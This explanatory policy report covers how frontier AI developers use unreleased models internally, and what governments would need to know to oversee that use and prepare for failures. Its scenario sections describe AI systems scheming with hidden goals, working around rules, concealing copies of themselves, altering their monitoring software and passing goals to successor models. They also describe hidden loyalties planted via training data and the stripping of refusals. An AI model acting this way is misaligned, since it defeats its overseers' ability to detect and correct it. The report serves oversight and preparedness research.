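# What governments would need to know about advanced AI systems used privately inside the companies that build them

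## What private use of advanced AI is, and why governments cannot see it from outside

Frontier developers, the companies that train AI models at or near the limit of current capability, use their newest models before they sell them. Employees use a new model to write code, run experiments, test other models or draft documents, usually weeks or months before any customer can reach it, and a few models never go on sale. Using an AI system inside the organisation that developed it is called internal deployment. Recent statutes call it "internal use" and give that phrase their own legal scope. Outsiders know little about the practice. The International AI Safety Report of 2025, the joint work of 96 experts, acknowledged this in a passage that *AI Behind Closed Doors* (Stix, Pistillo and colleagues, 2025) drew on for its own definition of internal deployment.

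### Two definitions

Stix and colleagues, writing for the testing organisation Apollo Research, count a system as internally deployed when the developer makes it available "exclusively" to its own organisation. *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (Kwon and Casper, 2026) uses nearly the same words. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (Charnock, Mehta Moreno and colleagues, 2026) objects to "exclusively". It counts any model that does "privileged tasks" inside the company, whether or not customers can use it too. Privileged tasks are those that materially shape the developer's research, development or operating infrastructure. The paper lists AI research and development, machine learning engineering, making training data, evaluating models, alignment and safety research, and maintaining core infrastructure.

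The definitions give different results for Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model that is unusually good at finding flaws in software. Anthropic opened it to staff on 24 February 2026, and on 7 April announced that a small group of partners would get it for defensive security work. Suppose an Anthropic engineer used the model throughout the spring to write training code for its successor. Under the "exclusively" definition, that work counts only until 7 April, even though the work itself doesn't change. Under the task definition, it counts throughout. Now suppose a colleague used the model in March only to draft sales plans. Stix and colleagues would count this because no outsider had the model yet, but Charnock and colleagues would not, because sales plans are not on their list of tasks.

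The gap is a little narrower than it looks, because Stix and colleagues use "AI system" to mean the model together with the prompts and databases around it. Under that definition, the engineer's set-up would still count in May, since no partner ever received the system with its internal instructions and data. *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* (Delaney, Maheshwari and colleagues, 2026) similarly defines its scope to include unreleased models and also released ones that the developer runs in-house with enhanced capabilities, wider access or weaker filters.

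A government would probably be safer using the task definition. A definition that says "exclusively", read literally, would exclude a company as soon as it gave a model to a dozen customers. Charnock and colleagues acknowledge that whether a model is unreleased still matters. They would keep "unreleased models" as a separate category because outsiders have particular trouble judging what such a model can do, and so what a thief could do with it.

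### How an internal system differs from the public product

The developer of a public chatbot trains it to refuse harmful requests, filters its inputs and outputs, and sets terms of use. The same developer can run the same model in-house without some or all of these restrictions. The clearest example is the helpful-only model, a version without the training or filters that make a model refuse. Developers have a decent reason to keep such versions, because testers learn very little about whether a model could help someone make a pathogen if it declines to answer. Anthropic's system card for Mythos Preview (April 2026) mentions a helpful-only version "which does not include any safeguards", and Delaney and colleagues point out that Anthropic used one in a trial of how much the model helped people with virology protocols. Anthropic's July 2026 system card for a later model, Claude Opus 5, describes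 testing a helpful-only version on tasks involving harmful influence campaigns, which the fully trained version refused.

Any employee with work to finish, not only researchers, may want safeguards off, because safeguards often reduce what a model can do, as Stix and colleagues note. Companies also have less commercial reason to put safeguards on internal systems, because customers don't see those systems fail. Stix and colleagues said they were speculating, because in April 2025 they had almost no public evidence of how developers safeguarded internal systems.

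Evidence has since appeared that an internal model may well refuse less than the public version while the company watches it more closely. Before opening Mythos Preview to staff at large, Anthropic held a 24-hour alignment review, its first such review, to gain assurance that the model would not damage internal infrastructure. OpenAI's system card for GPT-6 Astra (September 2026) lists stricter isolation, monitoring of everything the model does, including its written reasoning, and an alignment evaluation that can block internal use. "Weaker safeguards" fairly describes what the model itself will do, but it is a guess about the controls around the model, which may be weaker or stronger depending on the company.

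Privileged access is access to an internal system, or to versions and settings of it, that outside users do not get. Customers reach a model through a fixed interface, which the developer meters and logs. Some employees can bypass that interface to rewrite the system prompt (the standing instructions a model receives before every request), train variants of the model, or connect it to other tools. Rewriting the prompt can change a model's behaviour considerably. Stix and colleagues cite reports, seemingly confirmed by an engineer at Elon Musk's company xAI, that the system prompt of its Grok 3 model at one point included an instruction to ignore sources accusing Musk or Donald Trump of spreading misinformation. Grok 3 was a public product, and outsiders would find much less evidence if an employee instructed an internal model always to favour the employee's own interests.

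The model also gets more access. Kwon and Casper list permissions that no outside chatbot has: reading proprietary code, writing to experimental code, launching training runs, and calling on other AI systems, with one system deciding which others to start. Staff can simultaneously run many agents, which are AI systems that carry out multi-step tasks with little supervision. This makes it hard to say where the system an inspector might want to examine begins and ends. Anthropic wrote in the *Claude Mythos Preview System Card* that it had come to use the model "quite broadly", often with greater permissions and less frequent human involvement than earlier models had.

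As far as outsiders can tell, who has this access varies. It could be the whole company, including contractors, a few teams, or only the executives. Restricting access lowers the chance of misuse, but Stix and colleagues observe that it also leaves fewer people who could notice misuse.

Stix and colleagues grade companies' internal uses of AI by how autonomously the system works, from answering an employee's occasional questions, through taking over part of a project, to acting as a virtual worker that makes its own decisions on whole projects. Writers on the subject are most concerned about AI R&D automation, in which AI systems do the research and engineering that produces later AI systems. A current model writes training software, generates data, and proposes and runs experiments. This work produces a stronger model, which the developer then gives the same job, and the cycle can speed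 up as people do a smaller share of each round. Kwon and Casper conclude from this that what a company does internally with its best model this year affects what the public gets next year, and how soon. Developers have begun to publish measurements of how far this automation has gone.

Some sensitive uses are not research. Kwon and Casper also describe a company using a highly capable model to analyse detailed records of its users' behaviour and work out what keeps them engaged. Charnock and colleagues' list of privileged tasks does not clearly cover this use, so a government that adopted their definition would want to ask about it separately.

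### How long systems stay private

OpenAI had GPT-4 for about six months before releasing it in March 2023. Stix and colleagues also cite an Anthropic employee who told a journalist that the company had a model as capable as ChatGPT in May 2022, half a year before ChatGPT came out. For GPT-5, released in August 2025, the only firm figure is that METR, an outside organisation that tests frontier models, had access for three weeks. Delaney and colleagues take this as a sign that private periods have shortened, but the evidence is weak, as they partly acknowledge in a footnote, because OpenAI staff may have had the model for much longer.

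Mythos Preview has the best-documented dates. Anthropic opened it to staff generally on 24 February and to selected partners on 7 April, 42 days later. That is a minimum for the period of private use, since it leaves out any earlier use by a smaller group. The wider public got access only with the next generation, Claude Mythos 5 and Claude Fable 5. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the pair is dated 9 June. *Behold Mythos!* (2026), an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, describes them as the same model, with Fable 5 limited on subjects such as security and biology so that it can be released to general users. Anthropic's staff therefore had a model of this class about fifteen weeks before the public did.

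Later cases are vaguer. OpenAI's *GPT‑6 Astra* (2026), a page for business customers, puts the internal rollout "weeks before launch" without giving a number. The launch began on 3 September 2026 with a limited set of organisations, according to *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (Axios, 2026). Another OpenAI model, built to work alone for very long periods, was still in limited internal use on 20 July 2026, when the company published *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026). About two months earlier, OpenAI had announced that this model had disproved a conjecture in geometry. At some point the company paused staff access to the model and later restored it, and the public learned of the pause only after it had ended.

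Nearly all these figures come from the developers, mostly after the fact. They range from weeks to half a year, and there are too few to show a trend. The start date is usually missing, and a government would need it to know about a model during its private period.

Companies delay releasing models partly to test their safety, which *The Hidden AI Frontier* (Delaney and Acharya, 2025) calls good. But the paper also describes a commercial motive, since a company whose model speeds up research has little reason to sell the same help to its rivals. Some tools stay internal permanently, such as a coding assistant that Google trained on its own proprietary data. Stix and colleagues estimate that Safe Superintelligence, whose only planned product is a safe superintelligence, will very likely keep everything it builds before then to itself. They expected competition to push other developers in the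 same direction, but not all have followed. OpenAI began selling its strongest model within weeks of giving it to staff, and Anthropic said it held back Mythos Preview because of the danger of cyberattacks. Still, the commercial incentive to withhold models is real, and it grows as models get better at research.

### Why release produces signals and internal use does not

Once an AI product is on the market, a government learns about it without having to ask the developer. Users complain about its failures, researchers buy access and test it, journalists report what they find, and competitors compare it with their own models and point out its weaknesses. None of them needs the developer's permission, so officials can check the company's account against several others.

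None of that exists when a company does not release a model. The users are employees, often under confidentiality agreements. Researchers cannot buy access, reporters depend on leaks, and rivals may not know that the model exists. According to Kwon and Casper, information then flows only from the company to outsiders, when the company chooses. They add that timing is also a difficulty. Customers want stable versions, so a public product changes at release dates that outsiders can see. But staff can retrain an internal system and connect it to new tools from one day to the next, so there is no obvious time to ask about it.

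Companies do make some information public. OpenAI announced its geometry result, and in August 2026 it published *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*, which disclosed preliminary evidence that the still unreleased Astra might reach the "Critical" level of cyber capability. A government could learn from such announcements that a strong model existed, but not who was using it or with what permissions.

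The habit of checking safety at release comes from ordinary goods. Crash tests for cars and choking tests for toys protect the buyer, so it makes sense to run them before the sale. METR's *AI models can be dangerous before public deployment* (2025) explains why this approach suits AI poorly. Before a model is released, someone may steal it, an employee may misuse it, or it may pursue goals that nobody intended, and each of these can hurt people who aren't customers. A test just before launch comes too late to prevent harm in the preceding months.

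In the meantime, governments can read only what developers write about themselves. A safety framework is a developer's published policy on which capabilities or risks trigger which safeguards. Anthropic's is its Responsible Scaling Policy, and OpenAI's is its Preparedness Framework, the source of the "Critical" level. These frameworks describe what a company intends to do but don't show what it has done with any particular model. A system card covers one model's capabilities, tests and safeguards, but developers usually publish it at release, when the private period is already over. Mythos Preview was the first model for which Anthropic published a card without putting the model on general sale, but the card came six weeks after staff got the model.

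A safety case would fit internal deployment better. It is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe in a stated setting, including who uses it, what permissions it has and how it is monitored. Because the setting is part of the argument, a reader can see which changes would undermine it, such as a new permission to start training runs without approval. A government can use a safety case only if the developer shares it.

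### Public bodies that might receive information

A preparedness agency is a public body that plans for and responds to emergencies or national security threats, or advises those who do. No single office does all of this for AI. Emergency services would have to deal with the results of a serious failure, and Charnock and colleagues name California's Office of Emergency Services as one place for confidential reports on internal models. They also name two regulators, New York's Department of Financial Services and the European Union's AI Office. Security agencies deal with espionage and sabotage. Delaney and Acharya argue that no private company can match a government's expertise against hostile states, and want governments to share threat intelligence with developers as well as receive information from them.

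AI safety institutes are government bodies whose technical staff test models. Britain has the AI Security Institute, the United States has the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), and Japan, South Korea, Singapore, Canada and France have counterparts. Their staff are currently the officials closest to the models. CAISI's evaluations are voluntary. In August 2025, Delaney and Acharya described them as taking place before release but not earlier in development, and proposed extending them to those earlier stages. Anthropic gave Mythos Preview to government organisations and other outside testers to check it for risks including cyberattacks and loss of control, in which an AI system acts against its developer's intentions and people cannot readily stop or correct it.

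However, testing a model gives only a narrow view of how it is used. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) observes that outside evaluators have mostly worked through external interfaces, while the risks depend on how developers use and govern their models internally. An institute may know quite precisely how well a model finds software flaws without knowing how many copies are working in the company's codebase overnight, or who approved that.

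## What a failure of oversight could cause, and what an agency would need to prepare

Writers on internal deployment describe two possible disasters in some detail. In one, people lose control of an AI system that is helping to build its successors. In the other, the system obeys, and a few people use it to gain power that nobody outside the company can see or check. Stix and colleagues describe both but don't estimate how likely either is, so the arguments have to be judged step by step.

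### A model with hidden aims

The loss-of-control argument starts from the claim that developers cannot reliably give a model the goals they intend. Training may reward the wrong thing, such as by giving a coding model credit for code that passes the tests but doesn't work. A model may also behave well in training but differently in conditions that training did not cover. Researchers call the result misalignment. The claim is well supported, because researchers have documented both kinds of failure and have no robust fix for either.

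The next claim is that some misaligned models would hide their misalignment. Scheming is the usual word for an AI system's covert, strategic pursuit of goals its developers did not intend. More resources and fewer interruptions help with almost any long project, so a system trained to complete long projects may learn to acquire computing power and avoid shutdown. Hiding its intentions would help it do both. Stix and colleagues stress that a system could do all this without malice or fear. When they wrote, in April 2025, researchers had seen models scheme in controlled experiments, though not competently. In 2026, agents being tested at OpenAI and Anthropic broke into outside organisations' systems. This is stronger evidence that models will exceed their permissions, but it is not evidence that a model can keep a hidden goal through months of ordinary work, as the scenario requires.

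Then the company puts such a model to work on AI R&D, with wide access to code and computing. Developers already do this with the models they have. Stix and colleagues imagine a system told broadly to "improve AI R&D". It cuts the cost of training to a third, and its impressed developers give it larger tasks and more freedom. Then it is held up by slow ethics reviews, legal questions, and staff who want to change its objective. Working quietly around a rule gets results, so training reinforces the habit. The system could go on to keep concealed copies of itself, alter the software that monitors it, or undermine the safety research most likely to expose it. It also writes code and data for the next model, so it could pass its aims on. Experiments have shown that training can reinforce rule-breaking, but the paper gives only a hypothetical example, not a real case, of a model deliberately shaping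 its successor's goals inside a working company.

One of the better ways for a developer to catch problems early is to have staff or other AI systems read the model's written reasoning. But a developer can easily weaken this check by accident, even if the model isn't scheming. Delaney and colleagues report at least two incidents in which Anthropic accidentally trained models against their own written reasoning. Such training can teach a model to write reasoning that looks acceptable, whatever the model is doing. Mythos Preview was one of the models affected, and Anthropic said it was uncertain how much the mistake had changed the model's reasoning.

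The last step in the argument is that by the time anyone notices, the developer can't regain control. Stix and colleagues picture millions of copies spread across the company and its partners, working at a hundred times human speed and able to attack critical infrastructure. This is the least supported part of the argument, because the copies need chips, which are in buildings that have owners and can be powered off. Gruetzemacher (2026) separates cases in which regaining control would be extremely costly from those in which it would be impossible. An agency can plan a response to the first kind but can only try to prevent the second.

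### How fast research could speed up

The scenario gets worse if AI research accelerates, because people then have less time to examine each new model before it starts work on the next. Stix and colleagues offer a rough calculation. They use an estimate that algorithmic efficiency, which rises as a given result requires less computing, triples each year. If an internal AI system raised that yearly factor from three to nine, a normal year's progress would take half a year, since 9^(1/2) = 3.

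A ninefold efficiency gain in one year would mean that research had doubled in speed, not tripled as claimed, since two ordinary years also give a factor of nine. Research that ran three times as fast would improve efficiency 27-fold in a year and fit a normal year's progress into four months. A larger problem is that a fixed factor of nine per year gives steady growth, only steeper. In a runaway process, each round of improvement must shorten the next, and the calculation doesn't show that this would happen.

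Whether AI systems that do AI research would make progress accelerate depends on how quickly good ideas get harder to find. When algorithms become twice as efficient, the same chips can run roughly twice as many AI systems doing research. Progress then accelerates if each doubling of efficiency takes less than twice the research effort of the last, and slows if it takes more. Sceptics of rapid self-improvement expect it to slow, because researchers find the easy improvements first. They also argue that experiments are a bottleneck. An AI system may write the code for an experiment in minutes, but the training run still takes as long as the chips need. If half the time in a research project goes on thinking and coding and half on waiting for results, an AI that did the first half instantly would only double the pace.

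On the other side, Stix and colleagues cite a model of the feedback loop by Eth and Davidson (2025) and a Google DeepMind report, both of which describe accelerating progress as plausible. That is a modest claim, and Stix and colleagues conceded that full automation of AI R&D was not yet feasible. The sceptics have the stronger argument about an explosion in the strict sense, at least until someone shows that the returns to research hold up.

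But even if they are right, governments have a problem. If AI develops twice as fast, keeping a model private for six months hides what would normally be a year's progress. Officials who extrapolate from public products would be wrong about what exists and could not tell by how much.

### Power gathered in private

A few people could also do great damage with a system that works as intended. Stix and colleagues argue that a company could pull far ahead without outsiders noticing, because its gains would come from better software. Observers have mostly tracked AI progress through chips and electricity, and this progress might need no more of either. If the sceptics are right that faster research requires much more computing for experiments, progress will be slower but easier to see. Even then, a company could move chips from serving customers to its own research without buying any. An agency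 would therefore want to know how a developer divides its computing as well as how much it has.

The company, or a few people in it, would then control a workforce that they could copy at will and that never stops and cannot strike. Stix and colleagues suggest that such a firm could beat ordinary businesses in nearly any sector it entered, faster than regulators could respond. The argument that this economic power could lead to political power also appears in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025). Even a dictator needs other people to carry out orders, and they can refuse. If AI systems performed the key functions of the state and obeyed whoever commanded them, that check would disappear.

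Davidson, Finnveden and colleagues (2025) worked out how a small group might use this to take over a state, and Stix and colleagues summarise several routes. AI systems in government or the military might follow illegal orders, because their developers specified the limits badly or because someone trained a hidden loyalty into them. A model with a hidden loyalty behaves normally until it has a chance to serve one person. An employee could plant one by subtly changing training data, and it might then persist from one generation of models to the next. A group with much stronger cyber capabilities could also hack and commandeer automated forces. It could develop weapons in secret, turn an industrial lead into a military one, or paralyse the defenders before they had organised.

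Any of this could begin without a deliberate plan. In the paper's example, only an executive and a few trusted researchers get unrestricted access to the next model, perhaps just to prevent leaks, and they gradually start to use it for their own ends. This might require fewer accomplices and leave less of a paper trail than ordinary corporate abuse. Power could also shift without anyone seizing it, if a government came to depend on one company's systems for strategic decisions.

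Most of this is conjecture. It assumes AI that outperforms the best human experts at persuasion, military command and cyber operations, and nobody has carried out a coup of this kind. But governments control one of the conditions, because they decide whether to build automated forces that could be hacked. A defence ministry can also keep people in the chain of command, or buy from several suppliers, without learning any company's secrets.

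The two disasters can also combine. A group that used AI to seize power would have few people available to check what the AI was doing, so it would have to trust the system. This would give a system with hidden aims a good opportunity to pursue them.

This scenario is a problem for any scheme that relies on company reports, because the people who might be dangerous are the ones who sign them. Stix and colleagues propose anonymous whistleblower channels run by an independent third party, with penalties for retaliation. An agency worried about an executive would need such a channel, or direct access to usage records.

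### Means, motive and opportunity

Delaney and colleagues consider two more familiar sources of danger, and their scheme is easier to turn into questions. Autonomous misbehaviour is harmful action that a model takes on its own initiative. An insider threat is an employee or contractor who misuses, steals or alters a model, possibly on behalf of a foreign government or criminals. For each, they ask whether the model or person has the means to do harm and hide it, whether there is a motive, and whether permissions and monitoring leave an opportunity. Harm requires all three, so a developer can argue that a system is safe by showing that at least one is missing. Delaney and colleagues still want evidence on all three in case one argument fails.

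Without a strong model, a contractor with a grudge but no training in biology would lack the means to carry out a biological attack. Access to a helpful-only version could supply the means, leaving only the access controls, or a colleague who noticed something odd, to prevent the attack. Means, motive and opportunity take different forms in a model. Its means are skills such as hacking, persuasion and recognising when it is being tested, its motives are whatever goals training has given it, and its opportunities depend on what the company has connected it to.

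The scheme is most useful for showing how the strength of these arguments changes over time. "The model isn't capable of it" fails first, because models improve. "The controls would stop it" holds only as long as people keep attacking the controls to test them. Delaney and colleagues expect "the model wouldn't want to" to matter most in the long run, but developers are worst at proving this claim, since models sometimes behave well only because they recognise a test. Assurances about human insiders are hardly stronger. Anthropic acknowledged in February 2026 that defending against sophisticated insiders required more security than it had so far achieved. When a preparedness agency receives a reassuring report, it should first check which of the three arguments the report relies on most.

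Some of the paper's choices suit developers better than they suit an agency. Its test is whether an internal model adds risk beyond that of publicly available systems. That is a fair way to judge one company's decision, but an emergency planner has to deal with the total risk, which grows as public models become more dangerous, even though the added risk shrinks. The paper also largely sets aside outside hackers, on the ground that an internal model is probably no easier to steal than a released one, but the theft would do more harm because the model is stronger and defenders have never encountered it. Malfunctions are left out too, although losing its network harms a hospital whether or not the model intended it.

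### What each kind of harm would leave an agency to do

Delaney and colleagues group the harms that a failure of oversight could cause into sabotage of AI R&D, catastrophic misuse, and theft of model weights (the numbers learned in training that make up the model). These harms reach people outside the company at very different speeds.

Sabotage would take effect slowly, because a person or model that corrupts training data, tests or safety research today damages a successor model that customers may not receive for months. It would harm those customers, including any government department that builds the successor into its work, and the damage could compound with each generation of models. An agency would have more time to respond than in any other case, but would probably be less likely to notice the problem. If it did find out, it could keep the successor out of government systems, have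 an AI safety institute examine it, and press the developer to rebuild from a version that predates the tampering.

If someone misuses an advanced AI system, the agency may have almost no time to respond. A cyberattack can shut down a water company or a payment system within hours. A pathogen would spread for days or weeks before doctors recognised an unusual pattern. In both cases the victims have no connection with the developer. The agency's most valuable work would be getting operators to fix vulnerable software and laboratories to prepare tests before an attack. Afterwards it could isolate networks, treat the sick and find the person responsible, which would be much easier with the developer's usage logs.

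Theft of the weights does no immediate harm, but it is the hardest failure to reverse. Whoever holds the weights can train away the safeguards, run the model without monitoring and start automating their own AI research. If an agency learns of the theft quickly and the servers are within reach, it can try to seize them, but it cannot recall a copy that has gone abroad. It then has to assume that an adversary has all of the model's capabilities, and harden likely targets against them. It would also need to know which version was stolen, since a helpful-only copy can be misused immediately.

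### From decisions to information

An agency can prepare for extreme scenarios without believing they will happen. *AI Emergency Preparedness* (2024) examines the US federal government's ability to detect and respond to AI threats. It includes loss of control as one of three scenarios and borrows its approach from counter-terrorism, cybersecurity and pandemic planning, where experts routinely prepare for events whose form and date they can't predict.

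They do it by working backwards from what they would have to decide. Applied to internal deployment, that gives a fairly short list.

| Decision | What the agency would have to know | When |
|---|---|---|
| **Warning:** whether to alert ministers and other agencies | That a model with a new dangerous capability exists, when staff got it, and how widely they use it | By the first day of internal use |
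| **Protective measures:** what to harden, and in what order | What the model can attack, how far it exceeds public models, and how soon others may match it | Within days, while the lead lasts |
| **Response:** what to shut down, and who does it | Where copies run, what outside systems they can reach, who can stop them at night, and what else stops with them | Before any incident |
| **Recovery:** which systems to trust again | Which later models this one helped to build, the last version from before the failure, and what the logs show | Recorded from the start, out of the model's reach |

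A benchmark score helps with warning and a little with protection, but not with response or recovery. Response depends on operational details that system cards don't normally include, such as a phone number that someone will answer. Recovery depends on records that nobody can reconstruct later if the model was able to edit them. A government that asked only about capabilities would therefore learn that it should worry, but not how to respond or recover.

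### Plans written before the emergency

Stix and colleagues propose that governments and developers write a disaster resilience plan in advance, with help from outside experts and AI safety institutes. The plan would specify who is responsible for what, which powers each party may use, and where to cut off a failing system before the damage spreads. A government agency would hold the plan and have authority to investigate the causes of an incident and request remedies.

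The plan would be based on the developer's safety case, which the agency would receive before internal use began, at least for models whose capabilities appeared to threaten national security. Any incident that invalidated the safety case or weakened one of its claims would trigger the plan.

The failure of a claim in a safety case is a useful trigger because the developer has already written down what must stay true. Suppose the safety case claims that a monitoring system catches nearly every attempt by the model to change its own permissions. If staff then discover that the model changed them a week ago and no alarm sounded, the claim has failed, and nobody has to argue about whether the incident is serious.

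But this trigger is too sensitive. If the model slightly exceeded one permission and the monitor reported it a few minutes late, that would also weaken a claim, and an agency that treated every such event as a disaster would soon stop paying attention. Delaney and colleagues instead grade the reporting by how badly failures have undermined the safety case. They call for a comprehensive new safety case if the old one has been significantly invalidated and a targeted update if it has been partly invalidated, both within 14 days. That is reasonable for rewriting an argument but too long for stopping an attack. A workable plan would probably need one process for updating safety cases when claims are weakened, and an emergency process, measured in hours, for a model that is acting outside its limits or a copy that has left the company's systems.

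*Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents* (Somani, Friedman and colleagues, 2025), a study for RAND, found no clear threshold at which a loss of control should set off an emergency response, and no consistent approach to escalation across developers' safety frameworks. Apollo Research's *The Loss of Control Playbook* (2025) argues that there is a more basic problem, which is that policymakers lack a shared and usable understanding of what "loss of control" means, although the term already appears in legislation.

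Disaster plans also share a weakness with the safety cases they rest on. They start when someone notices a failure, and a scheming model would try to keep anyone from noticing. They therefore work better for theft, misuse and clumsy misbehaviour than for scheming, which worries the planners most.

### What an agency could do with a warning

Some warnings would give an agency time to prepare. Anthropic's staff had Mythos Preview six weeks before the partners who would use it to find and fix software flaws. An agency that learned of the model's abilities on the first day could have spent those weeks deciding which power grids and hospitals should get help first. The agency could have done this without any power over Anthropic, as long as it had the information and people able to understand it.

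Other warnings are much harder to use. If a developer reported that its AI research was now running at twice the normal speed, an agency could brief ministers and ask for more frequent reports. To slow the work down, it would need legal authority and the confidence to use that authority based on evidence supplied by the company. Stix and colleagues suggest that in high-stakes cases an agency might review and veto some decisions about internal use. Delaney and colleagues acknowledge that reporting is not sufficient, and that its value depends on whether regulators can assess what they receive.

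Containment also has technical limits. Somani and colleagues warn that firewalls and malware detection may not be enough, and that containment may fail if a system has gained significant control over resources before anyone detects it. Shutting a model down can also create risks. If the developer uses the model to watch for intruders, switching it off removes that monitoring during an emergency. Officials would want to discover such a problem in an exercise, and Somani and colleagues recommend that developers hold exercises regularly.

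RAND has started to rehearse the political side of a sudden AI crisis. Its "Day After AGI" exercises simulate a meeting of the US National Security Council's principals, who must recommend a response. Participants are given the scenario at the start, whereas real officials would first have to learn that something had happened inside a company.

China has gone further in its official documents. *Emergency Response Measures for Catastrophic AI Risk* (2025) reports that China classes AI security incidents alongside natural disasters, and that a national standards committee issued an emergency response guide for generative AI services in September 2025. Because the guide is for services, it may not cover a model that no customer uses.

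A theft or cyberattack could also cross borders within hours. Chatham House, the British foreign policy institute, argues that states and international bodies should agree on crisis tools in advance, so that they don't have to negotiate during an emergency. It suggests, for example, extending the Financial Stability Board's crisis arrangements to financial shocks caused by AI. Such tools would help a government that received a warning from abroad, but the first government to learn of the incident would still depend on what the developer had told it.

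## The questions proposed about access, uses and oversight

Four groups of researchers have published lists of what frontier developers should disclose about their internal use of AI. Stix and colleagues list documents a company would give a government agency, including a system card written before internal use begins, evaluation results, and the company's rules on who may use the model. Charnock and colleagues ask 15 questions about capabilities, usage, safety mitigations and governance. Delaney and colleagues group several dozen indicators under means, motive and opportunity. Chan, Padarath and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring AI R&D Automation*, propose 14 metrics for how far AI has taken over AI research and whether human oversight is keeping up.

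The lists overlap a good deal, but this is weaker evidence of independent agreement than it looks, because Charnock and colleagues drew on two of the other papers, and Delaney and colleagues took several indicators from Chan and colleagues. The proposals also differ in which models they cover. Delaney and colleagues would let a developer report mainly on its riskiest internal model and explain why the argument extends to similar ones. Charnock and colleagues would count every model that does privileged tasks. Two honest companies with identical practices could therefore report very different numbers if they followed different proposals.

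In the table, a dash means that the list has no such item.

| What a government would ask | Stix and colleagues | Charnock and colleagues | Delaney and colleagues | Chan and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who has access | Usage policy | Rough number, seniority, tiers | Counts by type of access | – |
| Who can use helpful-only versions | – | – | Number of people | – |
| What AI systems may do without approval | Usage policy covers AI systems too | Prohibited uses | Permissions, and whether models can extend them | Permission lists |
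| What the model does | Permitted applications | Kinds of task | Activities, including high-stakes decisions | Role in high-stakes decisions |
| How long it works alone | – | Seconds, minutes, hours or days | – | – |
| How much computing it gets | – | Share of internal use | AI spending against salaries | Split across all activities |
| How much people review | Cap on critical code written by AI | Share of training changes reviewed | Code merged without review | Defects by level of review |
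| What the company monitors | Usage patterns, anomalies | Behaviours and planned responses | Catch rate, false alarms | Attempts at subversion |
| Whether safeguards survive testing | Control evaluations | Stress tests | Tests of all safeguards together | Share of planted sabotage caught |
| Who can stop a deployment | A board with final authority | – | – | – |

### Who can use the model

The number of people with access to a model is one of the easiest items on any of the lists to provide, because a developer can get it from its own access-control system. Charnock and colleagues would accept an approximate number of employees, with their seniority and any tiers of access. Delaney and colleagues want separate counts of the employees and contractors who can only send the model requests, those who can fine-tune it (train it further to change its behaviour), and the few who can reach the weights,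 including those of retired models that are still highly capable.

The number of people at each tier of access is more useful to an agency than the total, because each tier carries different risks to plan for. A thousand people who send requests through a logged interface create some risk of misuse, but none of them can leave with a copy of the model. Ten people who can copy the weights create a risk of theft, which no agency could undo. Someone with fine-tuning access could plant a hidden loyalty in the model.

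A small number of people with access isn't necessarily good news either, because it leaves fewer people who could notice misuse. Headcounts can also be wrong because people keep their access after changing jobs, contractors share a login, or an AI agent acts under the account of the employee who started it. A count made on the last day of the quarter misses anyone who had access only for two weeks in the middle.

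Charnock and colleagues left "who has access" out when they cut their 15 questions to four priorities. They kept these:

- which concerning behaviours the company monitors, and how it plans to respond
- how the capabilities of internal models differ from those of public ones
- what safety mitigations are in place
- what share of changes to the training pipeline a human expert reviews, and how

They were looking for items that would be very informative to outsiders and impose little burden or risk on companies. They defend each of the four, partly by arguing that developers already publish something similar or may have to report it anyway, but they don't explain why they left out access. The reason may be that they consider details of which employees have access sensitive, as they say elsewhere. For a preparedness agency, the omission is a mistake, because the number of people with access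 is easy to produce and officials need it to estimate how many people could misuse or steal the model.

Delaney and colleagues ask about access, but they would put everything on insider threats in a confidential annex, because a malicious insider could use the details to avoid detection. This is a good reason to keep vetting criteria and monitoring methods confidential, but a weaker reason to withhold how many people have access, since a spy gains little from learning that 60 colleagues can fine-tune the model.

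Only Delaney and colleagues ask how many people can use versions with reduced safety filters, such as helpful-only models. The answer indicates how many could get dangerous help without having to trick the model, but it may well be too low if the company counts only users of its official helpful-only version. Anyone who can fine-tune the ordinary model may be able to train its refusals away, and some of the intermediate copies produced during training have no safeguards. They also ask whether the ordinary model reliably refuses clearly harmful requests from staff. If employees can easily get past its refusals, the number of people with helpful-only access hardly matters.

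On vetting, Delaney and colleagues ask for a summary of background checks for high-risk roles and a list of breaches of security rules, malicious or not. They also want the number of people the company has flagged as possible insider risks, as far as employment and privacy law allow. They treat a low number as evidence of safety, but it is only evidence if the company searches thoroughly for such risks. A company with no screening programme flags nobody, and a company that starts a good one will probably report more flags than before, even if its staff haven't changed. Nobody knows how many malicious insiders a company has missed, and Delaney and colleagues acknowledge that foreign agents are difficult to catch even with the best personnel security. An agency should at least ask what leads the company to flag someone.

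### Usage policies and the permissions of AI systems

Stix and colleagues want each developer to write an internal usage policy that sets out which staff and AI systems may use an internal model, and for what. The company would first test the model for dangerous capabilities and scheming, and an oversight board would use the results to decide who gets access. Security-cleared staff, such as a security research team, might get full access, while product and sales teams might get limited access or none. Staff would have to accept terms of use, as customers do, and might have to complete training first. As models became more capable, fewer people would be allowed to use them.

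That last rule is in tension with Stix and colleagues' fear of a small group gathering power in private. They answer that the board, and in some cases a government agency, would see who has access. How well this works depends on how independent the board is of the people with access. Stix and colleagues allow for an external board or even a team inside a government agency. For the most capable models, either would be safer than a committee of executives.

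A company can easily hand over its usage policy once it has written one. The policy shows what the company intends, but managers under deadline grant exceptions. Stix and colleagues suggest that readers could use the policy to check whether a company follows its own restrictions. They would also need the access logs to do this.

The policy covers AI systems because they may be the main users of a model in automated research. Stix and colleagues point to a Google DeepMind proposal to give an AI system its own identity and access controls, much as an employee has. Without them, the logs may list everything an agent did under the name of the employee whose account it used, and an investigator could not separate her actions from the agent's.

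Chan and colleagues propose a permission list. For each important action, such as changing production code, starting a training run or deploying a model, the company would record what human approval an AI system needs, if any, and note significant exceptions. Chan and colleagues rate this as fairly easy, because a company that uses agents has to make these decisions anyway. They also note that the list could mislead, since approval may be a formality. If an engineer approves 200 requests in an afternoon, the list will still show "human approval required" for all of them. Delaney and colleagues would also ask whether a model can extend its own access, and every agency should do the same. If it can, it could gain access beyond what the list shows.

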